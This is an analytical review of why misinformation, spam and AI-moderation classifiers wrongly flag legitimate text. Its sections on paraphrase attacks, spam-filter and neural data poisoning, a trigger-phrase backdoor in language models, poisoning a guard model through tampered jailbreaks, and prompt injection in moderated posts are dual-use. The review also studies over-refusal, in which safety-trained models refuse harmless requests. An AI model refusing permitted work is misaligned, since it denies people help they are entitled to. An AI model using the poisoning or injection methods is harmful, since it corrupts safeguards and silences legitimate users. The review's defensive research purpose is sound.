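A social network would probably block someone who submitted 900 versions of the same article. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) therefore limits the attacker to 50 tries per text, citing estimates that social networks let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day. Its system, TREPAT, presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, uses a language model to paraphrase the text. One version submits whole paraphrases, and the other tries the individual changes in them. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed, with whole paraphrases first and individual changes second.

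| Task | Recurrent network | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 75 / 55 | 56 / 39 | 73 / 49 | 75 / 39 |
| Fact-checking | 79 / 58 | 64 / 44 | 57 / 33 | 55 / 34 |
| Rumours | 29 / 21 | 17 / 14 | 22 / 18 | 22 / 18 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 43 / 21 | 30 / 19 | 23 / 15 | 23 / 13 |

The limit on tries makes attacks on long texts much less successful. BERT-ATTACK had changed 90 per cent of the verdicts on news articles, but it changed none when limited to 50 tries. TREPAT did better but still failed on most articles and threads.

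Even these rates would probably be lower on a real platform, because TREPAT uses the classifier's exact score after each try, which users normally can't see. The researchers assumed access to these scores partly so that nobody could use their program directly against a real service.

TREPAT's percentages are calculated over BODEGA's full test sets, including the credible texts, so they again mix all four outcomes. The formula above doesn't help with most of the lower rates. For example, half of the news articles are non-credible, so a success rate of 43 per cent could include no false positives.

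### Whether the meaning survived

If an attack changes the meaning of a text, a new verdict may be correct. Automatic similarity scores are meant to detect such changes, but the *Hannah and Her Sisters* example shows that they can fail, so all three teams also used some human checking.

For BODEGA, Przybyła and colleagues examined 80 altered texts and judged that 82.5 per cent had kept their meaning well enough for the original label to apply. The attacks changed the meaning of none of the 20 propaganda sentences, one of the 20 news articles, five fact-checking texts and eight rumour threads. The overall figure overstates how well such attacks generally preserve meaning, because the researchers chose the texts with the highest scores from a strong attack on the weakest classifier.

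Two linguists compared texts altered by TREPAT with those altered by the best rival program. They preferred TREPAT's version for preserving the meaning in 64 per cent of the propaganda cases and 75 per cent of the news articles, with the other tasks in between. This shows only that TREPAT was better than its rivals. In one case, it gave the mythical horse Sleipnir eight "hooves!" instead of eight legs. That is closer to the original than the rival version, which gave the horse six legs, but it isn't a faithful paraphrase.

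*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) extends BeamAttack, a program that compares many combinations of word changes at once, so that it can also delete words or leave them alone. The abstract gives a success rate of over 99 per cent, though the 6,503 successful examples analysed in the paper correspond to 97 per cent. The altered text often lost the original meaning. One claim, for example, said that the band Rage Against the Machine had "stopped being pants". When people read a sample for a research competition, they found that only 7 per cent had kept the original meaning, while 63 per cent had changed it and 30 per cent were nonsense.

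The sample came entirely from the fact-checking task, and 96 per cent of it came from attacks on a classifier already trained to resist them. BeamAttack may damage meaning less on other tasks or classifiers. But the automatic semantic similarity score for this task and classifier was 0.84, which seems high, so a high BODEGA score is weak evidence that a classifier made a mistake.

BeamAttack's success rate counts changes of verdict in any direction, and on hyperpartisan news and fact-checking it rounds to 100 per cent for all three classifiers tested. Nearly every credible text in those two tasks must therefore have been reclassified as not credible. Given the human check, it seems likely that many of the reworded claims had become false or meaningless, and that the classifiers were right to reject them. The success rate is therefore not strong evidence that almost any true claim can be reworded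 until a classifier rejects it.

### True news in a tabloid style

In another kind of test, researchers rewrite each article once in a fixed style, without searching for a version that fools the classifier. This is closer to what a journalist does when writing in a lively style.

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite true articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and false ones in the style of CNN. They tested 13 detectors on three collections of articles, PolitiFact (mostly political), GossipCop (celebrities) and LUN (reliable news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda). They also developed a more robust detector called SheepDog. The table gives macro-F1 before and after rewriting.

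| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.87 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 → 0.42 | 0.56 → 0.40 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.63 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.26 | 0.71 → 0.33 |
| SheepDog | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.93 → 0.86 |

These scores combine true stories labelled fake with false stories labelled real, and the paper doesn't report the two errors separately. But some scores are so low that they must include many false positives. LLaMA2 scored 0.26 on GossipCop, worse than the 0.33 it would have scored by labelling everything fake. Half of the test articles were true, and LLaMA2 must have labelled at least 30 per cent of them fake to score so low, even if it missed every false one. It was already poor at detecting fake celebrity news, so the new style didn't cause all of these errors.

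The results for RoBERTa are cleaner evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the LUN test with the true articles in the style of *The Sun*, a British tabloid, and left the false articles as they were. RoBERTa scored 0.68 with *The Sun* and 0.52 with the *National Enquirer*. Because the false articles were the same in both tests, the difference must come entirely from the true articles. This implies that the false positive rate was roughly 25 to 35 percentage points higher in the *National Enquirer* style.

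RoBERTa's small drop on GossipCop shows that the effect varies a lot. Wu and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on LUN learn to rely on style because its satire, hoaxes and propaganda are each written in a distinctive style. LUN's test set also comes from different publishers than its training set, so learning particular publishers' styles doesn't help a detector on the test set.

SheepDog learns to ignore style by training on each article alongside two rewritten versions, one sober and one sensational. Its training minimises

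style loss + news loss + attribution loss.

The style loss grows when the verdicts on an article and its rewritten version differ, and the news loss grows when a verdict is wrong. The attribution loss trains SheepDog to also give a reason for its verdict, such as a lack of credible sources. Most of SheepDog's improvement over ordinary RoBERTa came from the rewritten versions. Without them, its score on the rewritten LUN articles fell from 0.86 to 0.53, almost the same as RoBERTa's.

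Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) studied tone separately from publishers' styles in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*. They had a language model make articles more positive, negative or neutral while keeping the facts. They recorded each article's true label and the detector's verdicts before and after the change, which separates new false positives from successful evasions. Detectors tended to label neutral articles real and emotional ones fake, so an accurate report that expresses anger or delight is more likely to be falsely flagged. Their solution is to have a language model rewrite every article in a neutral tone before it reaches the detector, both in training and in use.

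### When the subject matters more than the style

Removing an article's lively style doesn't always stop models from suspecting that it is fake. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) measured false positives by asking four language models to judge true GossipCop articles from the text alone. DeepSeek-V3.2's false-positive rate was 10.1 percentage points higher for entertainment stories than for hard news, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap.

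Rewriting the entertainment stories as hard news made little difference to the gap, and the changes were inconsistent, which suggests that style was not the cause. Lai's reading of a sample of the errors suggests that the gap arose because the models treated claims about people's private lives as impossible to verify and entertainment journalism as a less credible genre. Telling DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker for entertainment news cut its false positives by about half without a detectable loss in the share of fake stories it caught, but the same instruction barely helped GPT-5.2.

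One weakness is that DeepSeek, the model with the largest gap, also sorted the articles into genres. Two people checked a sample of 400 of its labels, and GPT-5.2 had a similar gap on the same articles, so its sorting probably doesn't explain the result.

### True news that a machine has written

Detectors can learn to associate the distinctive style of AI-generated text with falsehood. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained ten detectors on true articles by people, fake articles by people and fake articles by ChatGPT, then tested them on true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The table shows the false positive rates of four of the detectors on celebrity news.

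| Detector (large version) | True articles by people | True articles paraphrased by ChatGPT | The same paraphrases, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 19% | 76% | 9% |
| BERT | 13% | 47% | 11% |
| DeBERTa | 7% | 62% | 6% |
| ALBERT | 7% | 42% | 6% |

The paraphrases don't seem to have been worse than the originals. Two of the researchers compared 100 pairs from each of their two collections and rated both versions almost equally for clarity, credibility and news style.

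The training data is enough to explain the bias. Every machine-written example in it was fake, which creates a stronger version of the shortcut that made the word "gay" a sign of toxicity. The detectors caught between 98 and nearly 100 per cent of ChatGPT's fake celebrity stories, but only 56 to 78 per cent of those written by people.

Su and colleagues added true articles paraphrased by ChatGPT to the retraining data. This nearly eliminated the problem, and the share of human-written fake stories that RoBERTa caught rose from 78 to 84 per cent. They don't report results for true articles by people or fake ones by ChatGPT. The second omission matters because they seem to have made about twice as many true paraphrases as there were machine-written fakes. If all the paraphrases went into training, a machine's style would have become a sign that a story was true.

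*Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (Das and Dodge, 2025) found that detectors were worse at catching fake news after a language model had paraphrased it. These errors are missed fake news, so they don't contradict the high false positive rates on true paraphrases, but they do show that detectors don't always flag a machine's style. Das and Dodge suspect that the paraphrasing shifted the articles' emotional tone, which would fit the finding that neutral text tends to pass.

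When someone uses AI to polish an accurate article, a calmer tone should make a false flag less likely, but a recognisable machine style could make one more likely if the detector's training data resembled Su's. None of these studies tested light editing, such as correcting grammar, which presumably leaves fewer traces than a full paraphrase. The success rates of BODEGA's attack programs are also a poor guide to a writer's risk, because most of those programs keep trying until the verdict changes, while a writer normally submits one version.

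A company could easily reproduce the imbalance in Su's training data by accident. If it used recent AI-generated hoaxes as its fake examples and newspaper archives for its true ones, nearly all the machine-written text would again be fake. The resulting filter could flag an accurate article by someone who had used AI to improve their English.

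## Corrupted training data

An attacker can also deliberately create an imbalance like the one in Su's training data. Many filters keep learning from new examples, some of which come from strangers. For instance, anyone can send an email that ends up in a spam filter's training data. An attacker can therefore teach a filter to flag text that other people haven't written yet.

### A spam filter that learns the wrong words

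The classic demonstration is *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), in which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. Most earlier attacks on spam filters had tried to get spam delivered, but this one blocked legitimate mail. Other researchers had already used the same idea against a program that learns to block computer worms.

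The attacker sends the victim emails full of ordinary words. The victim's organisation retrains the filter every week or so and includes these emails among its examples of spam. The label is correct, since the emails are unwanted, but the filter learns to associate the ordinary words with spam and starts to block legitimate messages that use them.

SpamBayes gives each word a spam score,

score = s / (s + g),

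where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and g is the share of good messages that do. (It also pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value.) Suppose a word occurs in 10 of 1,000 spam messages and 100 of 1,000 good ones. Its score is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10) = 0.09, which makes it a sign of good mail. The attacker then sends 100 messages that contain it. The word now occurs in 110 of 1,100 spam messages, so its score rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.50.

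SpamBayes scores a message by combining the scores of up to 150 of its words, ignoring any word that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. It labels the message good if the combined score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. At 0.50, the word no longer counts in a message's favour. With 165 planted messages instead of 100, it would score above 0.6 and count against the message.

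A wrong guess weakens the attack only slightly. If the planted messages omit a word with the same original counts, that word's score falls only from 0.091 to 0.083.

### Dictionary and focused attacks

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can put a whole dictionary into each attack message. Nelson and colleagues tested this by training the SpamBayes filter on 10,000 real emails, half of them spam. When they added 101 attack messages (about 1 per cent of the total), each containing the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of good mail. An ordinary English dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and misspellings found in real mail.

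The 1 per cent figure makes the attack look smaller than it was, because the planted messages were very long. When they made up 2 per cent of all messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on message length would have forced the attacker to send far more messages.

In a focused attack, the attacker tries to block one particular message by guessing some of its words and sending spam that contains them. A contractor could send a client spam containing the names of a rival company, its products and its employees, so that the client's filter blocks the rival's bid. The scores of rare words, such as names, are especially easy to corrupt. A name that occurs in 2 of 1,000 good messages and no spam has a score of 0 by the formula above, and five spam messages containing it raise the score to 0.71.

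*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives fuller results from training sets of about 1,000 messages, again with 1 per cent planted. The table shows how SpamBayes classified the targeted message, with and without a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI).

| Share of the target's words guessed | Spam, no defence | Unsure, no defence | Spam, with RONI | Unsure, with RONI |
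|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 22% | 3% | 21% |
| 30% | 5% | 65% | 5% | 59% |
| 50% | 23% | 71% | 20% | 61% |
| 90% | 79% | 21% | 62% | 19% |
| 100% | 86% | 14% | 66% | 13% |

An attacker with partial knowledge usually gets the message marked "unsure". The harm depends on the recipient's email program, since some put such messages in a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox.

RONI trains small trial filters with and without each new message, and discards the message if it makes them noticeably worse. It caught every dictionary attack message, but also discarded about 3 per cent of ordinary mail. It removed only 7 to 25 per cent of the focused attack messages, because the mail used to test the trial filters seldom resembled the one message that the attack targeted. It also made training about a hundred times slower.

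Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the two thresholds after each round of training. Under a dictionary attack, this kept the filter from marking good mail as spam, but it also made the filter mark nearly all the real spam as "unsure".

### Integrity and availability

Barreno and colleagues call an attack that causes false negatives an attack on integrity, because it lets harmful material into the system. They call an attack that causes false positives an attack on availability, because it keeps out things that people want. As an example of an attack on availability, they describe a merchant who gets a security system to block a competitor's customers.

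An availability attack can also let harmful material in. If a dictionary attack fills the spam folder with legitimate mail, the user may switch off the filter, which lets all the spam through.

Trigger phrases and planted comments exploit a filter's existing weaknesses, whereas corrupted training data creates a new one.

### Planted examples that hide their purpose

In a word-counting filter, a planted message affects mainly the words it contains, so a defender can search for them. This isn't true of a neural network. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, looked for a set of planted examples P that minimises

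error on the target texts, after training on D + P,

where D is the ordinary training data and "error" means any verdict other than the one the attacker wants. Their search program replaced words in the planted examples until these shared no words with the phrase under attack.

They tested this on a classifier that sorts sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. They tried to make it label any sentence containing the title of a James Bond film as positive. With 50 planted training examples that contained the title, the classifier labelled all 100 negative test sentences positive. With 50 that shared no words with the title, it labelled 49 per cent of them positive. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, so routine testing would not reveal either attack.

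The training set had 67,439 examples, most of which were sentence fragments. The fifty planted examples made up less than 0.1 per cent of the total, or 0.7 per cent if the fragments are left out.

The planted examples without the title were also hard to find. Many were not fluent English, so the researchers ranked the training sentences by how unusual they were according to a language model. The top 9 per cent contained only 18 of the 50 planted examples. A second method found 42, but it required reading 1,555 sentences and worked only if the defender already knew which phrase was under attack. Stopping the training early weakened the attack but also lowered accuracy.

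This experiment made a model label criticism as praise. A comparable false-positive attack on a moderation filter would make the filter treat a politician's name as a sign of misinformation. The method could in principle push text toward either label, but Wallace and colleagues did not test it on a moderation filter.

### Retraining a guard model on collected attacks

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested false positives in a modern guard model in their paper *Rapid Poison*. They studied Rapid Response, a method they say Anthropic uses in its safeguards. When a jailbreak gets past the guard, a language model writes variations on it, and the guard trains on these as examples of unsafe requests. Huang and colleagues tampered with some of the collected jailbreaks so that harmless text of a chosen kind ended up among the unsafe examples.

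They retrained Llama Guard 4 on 6,000 examples. Eighteen altered jailbreaks corrupted about 1 per cent of these examples. The table shows how often the guard then flagged harmless requests of the targeted kind.

| Target of the attack | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% |
| Questions about professional law | 98% |
| Requests that mention ChatGPT | 95% |
| Questions about high-school biology | 47% |
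| User requests in general | up to 88% |

Without the attack, the guard flagged almost no harmless questions in any of the formats or subjects tested. After the narrower attacks, it flagged an average of 77.8 per cent of harmless questions on the five targeted subjects, compared with 4.7 per cent on other subjects. The guard that had learned to flag requests mentioning ChatGPT flagged fewer than 12 per cent of those mentioning Claude or Gemini. A company that monitors only its overall false positive rate could easily miss such an attack.

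As in the spam attack, the attacker does not need to mislabel anything. The altered messages really are jailbreaks, so the company has good reason to collect them. A company may use the same guard for all its customers, so the damage could be much wider than in Zhang's fine-tuning attacks on GPT models, which affect one customised copy.

The researchers attacked their own version of the system, not one in use. The 18 altered jailbreaks made up 2 per cent of their collection of about 900. An attacker would presumably need more against a company that collects jailbreaks from more users. The choice of language model also matters. The researchers used Gemini to write the variations because GPT and Claude refused.

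### Does more training data dilute the poison?

In SpamBayes, more ordinary mail makes common words harder to corrupt. If the victim in the worked example had ten times as much mail, the same 100 planted messages would raise the word's score only to 0.17.

More clean training data doesn't seem to protect large language models from planted documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), using planted documents to teach a model to produce gibberish whenever it encountered a trigger phrase. One hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models had seen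 more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

A likely reason is that the clean text contained few or no examples of the trigger, so adding more of it did not weaken the association. Similarly, more good mail does not teach a spam filter that a name is harmless if none of that mail contains the name. A new candidate or a newly discovered disease would therefore be an easier target in a misinformation filter than a familiar subject with thousands of harmless examples.

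Souly's models generate text rather than classify it, however, so their gibberish is not a false positive. The team also carried out an attack on integrity by fine-tuning chat models to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The team didn't test whether the gibberish attack would survive the safety training that companies normally add later, and further training on clean data weakened another of their attacks.

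The finding could still plausibly apply to classifiers, since many are built on language models. Wallace and colleagues also tried to make a text generator write negative comments about the iPhone, and found this harder than changing a classifier's output. With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20 per cent of the generator's comments were negative. None of these studies tested the finding directly on a moderation classifier, which would require holding the number of planted examples fixed while increasing the clean data.

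### False reports from users

The easiest way to supply a false label on a social network is to falsely report a post. If the platform trains its classifier on user reports, a group that reports a harmless post as hateful adds false labels to the training data. Reports can also get a post removed without changing the classifier, by triggering a review or an automatic penalty.

The clearest evidence of attempts to influence a classifier through user feedback comes from Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers attacked the filter's integrity by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" so that it would let similar mail through. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the attempts changed what the filter let through.

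He also describes "feedback weaponization", in which people use feedback against legitimate content. In one case, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's position in app stores. That attack targeted a ranking rather than a text classifier.

Meta uses the term mass reporting for coordinated complaints meant to get an account or post wrongly removed. In *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021), Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that targeted activists and other government critics. The network relied mainly on real and duplicate accounts and had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against its targets. A few months earlier, Facebook had removed a Vietnamese group called E47 that encouraged its members to report posts they disliked (Pearson, *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese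 activists*). Neither source gives the number of complaints that succeeded.

Better evidence of harm comes from Serbia. Journalists there recorded at least 12 attacks on the Instagram accounts of independent media in January 2026, according to MFRR's *Serbia* (2026), a statement by European press freedom groups. Meta suspended two photojournalists after dozens of fake profiles filed false reports against them. In other cases, the attackers sent thousands of fake followers to an account, so Meta automatically suspended it for unusual activity. Meta restored all the accounts after their owners contacted it.

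In May 2026, Facebook suspended the accounts of five journalists and activists in Bangladesh shortly after strangers contacted them. Dismislab's *Send. Unsent. Suspended* found online tutorials on using false reports to get accounts suspended, and the tutorials closely matched the victims' experiences. Dismislab could not establish whether false reports caused these suspensions or whether AI made the decisions, and Meta did not answer its questions.

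The evidence from Ethiopia is more disputed. *When AI moderation becomes a weapon* (Sugebo, 2026) describes a TikTok creator with 5.4 million followers who lost many posts and blamed mass reporting. In a statement published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia*, TikTok replied that the article offered only anecdotes. The company said a report starts a review and that it acts on violations, not the number of reports.

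Mass reporting could work even if TikTok's description is accurate, because every review is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 1 in 100 harmless posts, and their mistakes are independent. If a campaign gets 200 of someone's harmless posts reviewed, the victim loses two on average and has an 87 per cent chance of losing at least one. Several wrong removals in a short time could make an innocent account look like a repeat offender.

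None of these campaigns provides evidence that false reports altered a trained model. The speed of some suspensions suggests that the reports triggered enforcement directly, since retraining would normally take longer. A corrupted classifier would start to flag similar posts by people whom nobody had reported. To detect this, a researcher would need to compare how the classifier labeled the same posts before and after retraining, but outsiders can't usually run old versions of a platform's classifier.

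Platforms disclose little about how they protect this training data. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes removing material from known influence operations before training its AI models, but the passage is about models that generate text, not the classifiers that moderate posts. A false report could still affect a classifier's training data indirectly, if a reviewer wrongly upholds it and the platform uses reviewers' decisions as training labels. The harmless post would then be labeled as a violation. A successful appeal would restore the post, but the wrong label would remain unless the platform also corrected it.

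## Language models as moderators and fact-checkers

A general language model can apply a moderation policy without training on a platform's labelled posts, so false reports cannot directly affect its verdicts. It can also follow written exceptions, such as one that allows people to quote a false claim to rebut it.

Recent models are still sensitive to how a prompt is worded. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested them on legal rules, which, like moderation policies, have definitions and exceptions. One task was to recognise hearsay, roughly a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 35 of 47 cases right, Claude Opus 4.7 got 39 and GPT-5.4 got 40, while the paper's own rule engine got 45. Forty-seven cases are too few to rank the models reliably. Across the full set of 949 cases, most of GPT-5.4's disagreements with the engine came from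 its sensitivity to the wording of the classification prompt, and few came from trouble with rules that have several parts.

Leaving one sentence out of a prompt can cause false positives. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) used two language models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, to check claims against tables of figures. Llama 3.3 labeled any claim that involved rounding as false, so the researchers changed the prompt to allow small rounding differences. Most of the claims that Qwen3 rejected also differed from the data only by rounding. Most people would accept "about 3 million" for 2.98 million without being told to, but if a policy doesn't mention rounding, how strictly claims are checked depends on the model.

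### Instructions inside the judged text

The model receives the policy and the post as one stream of text, so it is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the post for the model to follow. These instructions can be ordinary sentences, unlike the optimised strings that made Llama Guard block harmless prompts.

People who hide instructions in their own posts presumably want those posts to pass moderation. To cause a false positive, an attacker has to put the instruction where the model will read it alongside somebody else's post. Replies and quoted posts seem more useful for this than profile text, because people write their own profiles and seldom want their own posts flagged. Some moderation prompts do include profile text, though. In August 2026, users of X exploited profile text to make its chatbot, Grok, post offensive messages, according to IBTimes UK's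 *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026).

The attacks that planted instructions in retrieved documents showed that newer models are harder to manipulate this way. But those attacks aimed at refusals, and the Grok incident involved no moderation decision, so neither measures how often posts are wrongly flagged.

### How safety training teaches a model to refuse harmless requests

Training models to refuse harmful requests also makes them refuse some safe ones, a side effect called over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), an early test of over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused 38 per cent of the safe prompts outright. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) has 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories, including a subset that remains hard for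 strong models.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for over-refusal. One of its examples is a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors would pose as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but safety training pairs the whole request with a refusal, including harmless phrases such as "can you help me" and "create a video", which the paper calls refusal triggers.

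The training they studied minimises

α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests).

The first loss is small when the model gives a high probability to a refusal, and the second is small when it gives a high probability to a helpful answer. At α = 1, the model learns only from refusals. At a lower α, the harmless examples counteract the refusals, but they can correct an association between "create a video" and refusal only if they include requests of that kind.

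To test this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request. A request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of it legally and securely. They also rewrote each cleaned request three times, each version further from the original. The table shows how often an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused these requests before and after safety training.

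| Harmless request | Before training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with the harm removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The α = 1 column is weak evidence, because a model trained only to refuse may refuse anything. The last column is more informative because the model was also trained to answer harmless requests. It refused less often as the wording and content moved away from the harmful originals, but its refusal rate barely changed when only the wording did. The model therefore seems to have tied refusal to the subject and the actions described as well as to particular phrases. In a separate test on Llama 2, the ordinary requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers in its internal representations than the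 ones it answered.

The researchers then compared two sets of harmless training examples. One was Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 instructions and answers, and the other was 248 examples made from the triggers themselves. The same version of Llama 3 gave these results after training on each set.

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With trigger examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: ordinary chat requests (Koala) | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
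| Refused: school maths problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refused: database tasks (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refused: hard subset of OR-Bench | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Answered: harmful requests (SorryBench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Xue and colleagues attribute the database result to words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute", which sound dangerous in a safety context but are routine in SQL, a language for querying databases. That can't explain the result on maths problems. One possible reason is that the model learned to answer only requests resembling those in Alpaca, which differ from the harmful requests in length, phrasing and many other ways besides harm. The trigger examples would have prevented this because they differed from the harmful requests in little except harm. Dixon and colleagues did something similar when they balanced the harmless passages containing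 the word "gay".

The collapse on maths also depended on the training method. The Alpaca version trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for suitable replies instead of giving it replies to copy, refused no maths problems. But it still refused 98.5 per cent of the hard OR-Bench prompts, compared with 57.1 per cent for the version trained on trigger examples.

The paper's claim that its method brings refusals below their starting level is wrong for this model, since every refusal rate in the last column is higher than before training. The method also let through more harmful requests than Alpaca did. Because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", they could have missed polite evasions or counted an apology followed by an answer as a refusal. They used small models that were already old in 2026, so the rates don't indicate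 what users of current commercial models experience.

### Safeguards that run alongside the model

AI companies also screen requests and answers with separate classifiers, for which the published false positive figures are far lower. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained on examples that language models generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. These filters raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. For the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on real traffic, or 500 per million.

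Both figures count all refusals, including correct ones, so the number of harmless requests refused should be somewhat lower. But the error rate can be much higher than average for people who work near a forbidden subject. Suppose one request in a thousand is a harmless question about dangerous microbes, and all 500 refusals fall on such questions. A microbiologist would then find half of these questions blocked, while almost nobody else would notice the filter. Anthropic's documentation recommends retrying a refused request on another model, which reduces the harm if the second model answers well.

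### Checking news from memory

A model that judges whether a claim is true has a further problem because it may never have encountered the event the claim describes. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT 3.5 about 40 political headlines, half of them true. Its verdicts were as follows.

| | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
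|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| False headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The model caught 90 per cent of the false headlines, but a platform would have to decide how to treat the headlines it labelled "unsure". The false positive rate would be 20 per cent if the platform flagged only headlines labelled false, and 85 per cent if it also flagged the "unsure" ones.

Showing ChatGPT's verdicts to some of the 2,159 American participants made no significant difference overall to how well they told true headlines from false ones. When ChatGPT had labeled a true headline false, the share of people who believed it fell by about 13 percentage points, although this result is based on only four headlines. When its verdict on a false headline was uncertain, the share who believed the headline rose by 9 points.

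Fact-checks written by people improved discernment (the share of true headlines believed minus the share of false ones believed) by 18 points, mostly by making participants more willing to believe true headlines. Part of their advantage over ChatGPT's checks could come from how the checks were labeled. Participants who saw ChatGPT's checks knew that ChatGPT had written them, whereas those who saw the human-written checks were told only that they would see fact-checking information.

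Models newer than ChatGPT 3.5 also do worse on claims they can't have seen in training. *CANDY* (2025), a collection of Chinese claims, separates those that could have appeared in a model's training data from those that could not. GPT-4o averaged 86.2 per cent accuracy on the first kind and 76.2 per cent on the second. A filter for breaking news deals almost entirely with the second kind.

### Checking a claim against a document

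Giving the model the evidence removes much of this difficulty. *SciTrue* (2026) reports that an ensemble including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 96.2 for judging pairs of scientific claims. The ensemble also used the fact that the claims came in pairs, a clue that a moderator looking at a single post wouldn't have.

In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), models compared claims about court cases with the full text of the court's opinion. They accepted between 89 and 100 per cent of the claims that the opinion supported. Their main mistake was to accept unsupported claims, including 15.4 per cent of those the opinion didn't mention and 4.3 per cent of those it contradicted. It is presumably easier to notice a contradiction in a long document than to be sure that something is missing from it.

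*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a stricter fact-checking product that makes the opposite trade-off. It combines three models from different companies. Readers A and B read every claim, and Reader C joins in unless A and B both find the claim supported with high confidence. Evidence against a claim counts only if two readers agree. The test used 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, with each claim paired with a source document.

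| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| Reader A alone | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9% |
| Reader B alone | 88.4% | 66.3% | 77.3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the other two columns, and by this measure the product matches the best published systems. But it wrongly rejects 18.1 per cent of supported claims, while Reader A rejects 10.9 per cent. Hobbs and Hinson tested Reader C alone on a sample of about 3,000 claims. It wrongly rejected 20.3 per cent of the supported claims and caught 79.5 per cent of the unsupported ones.

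Whether catching more unsupported claims justifies rejecting more supported ones depends on how common unsupported claims are. In the largest of the 11 datasets, the documents support 15,102 claims and fail to support 1,269. Based on the published rates, GauntletScore caught about 150 more unsupported claims than Reader A did, but rejected nearly 1,200 more supported ones. About a third of its rejections were correct, compared with nearly half of Reader A's. GauntletScore still has the higher balanced accuracy on this dataset, 87.8 per cent against 85.8, because the measure gives equal weight to each kind of claim, however rare.

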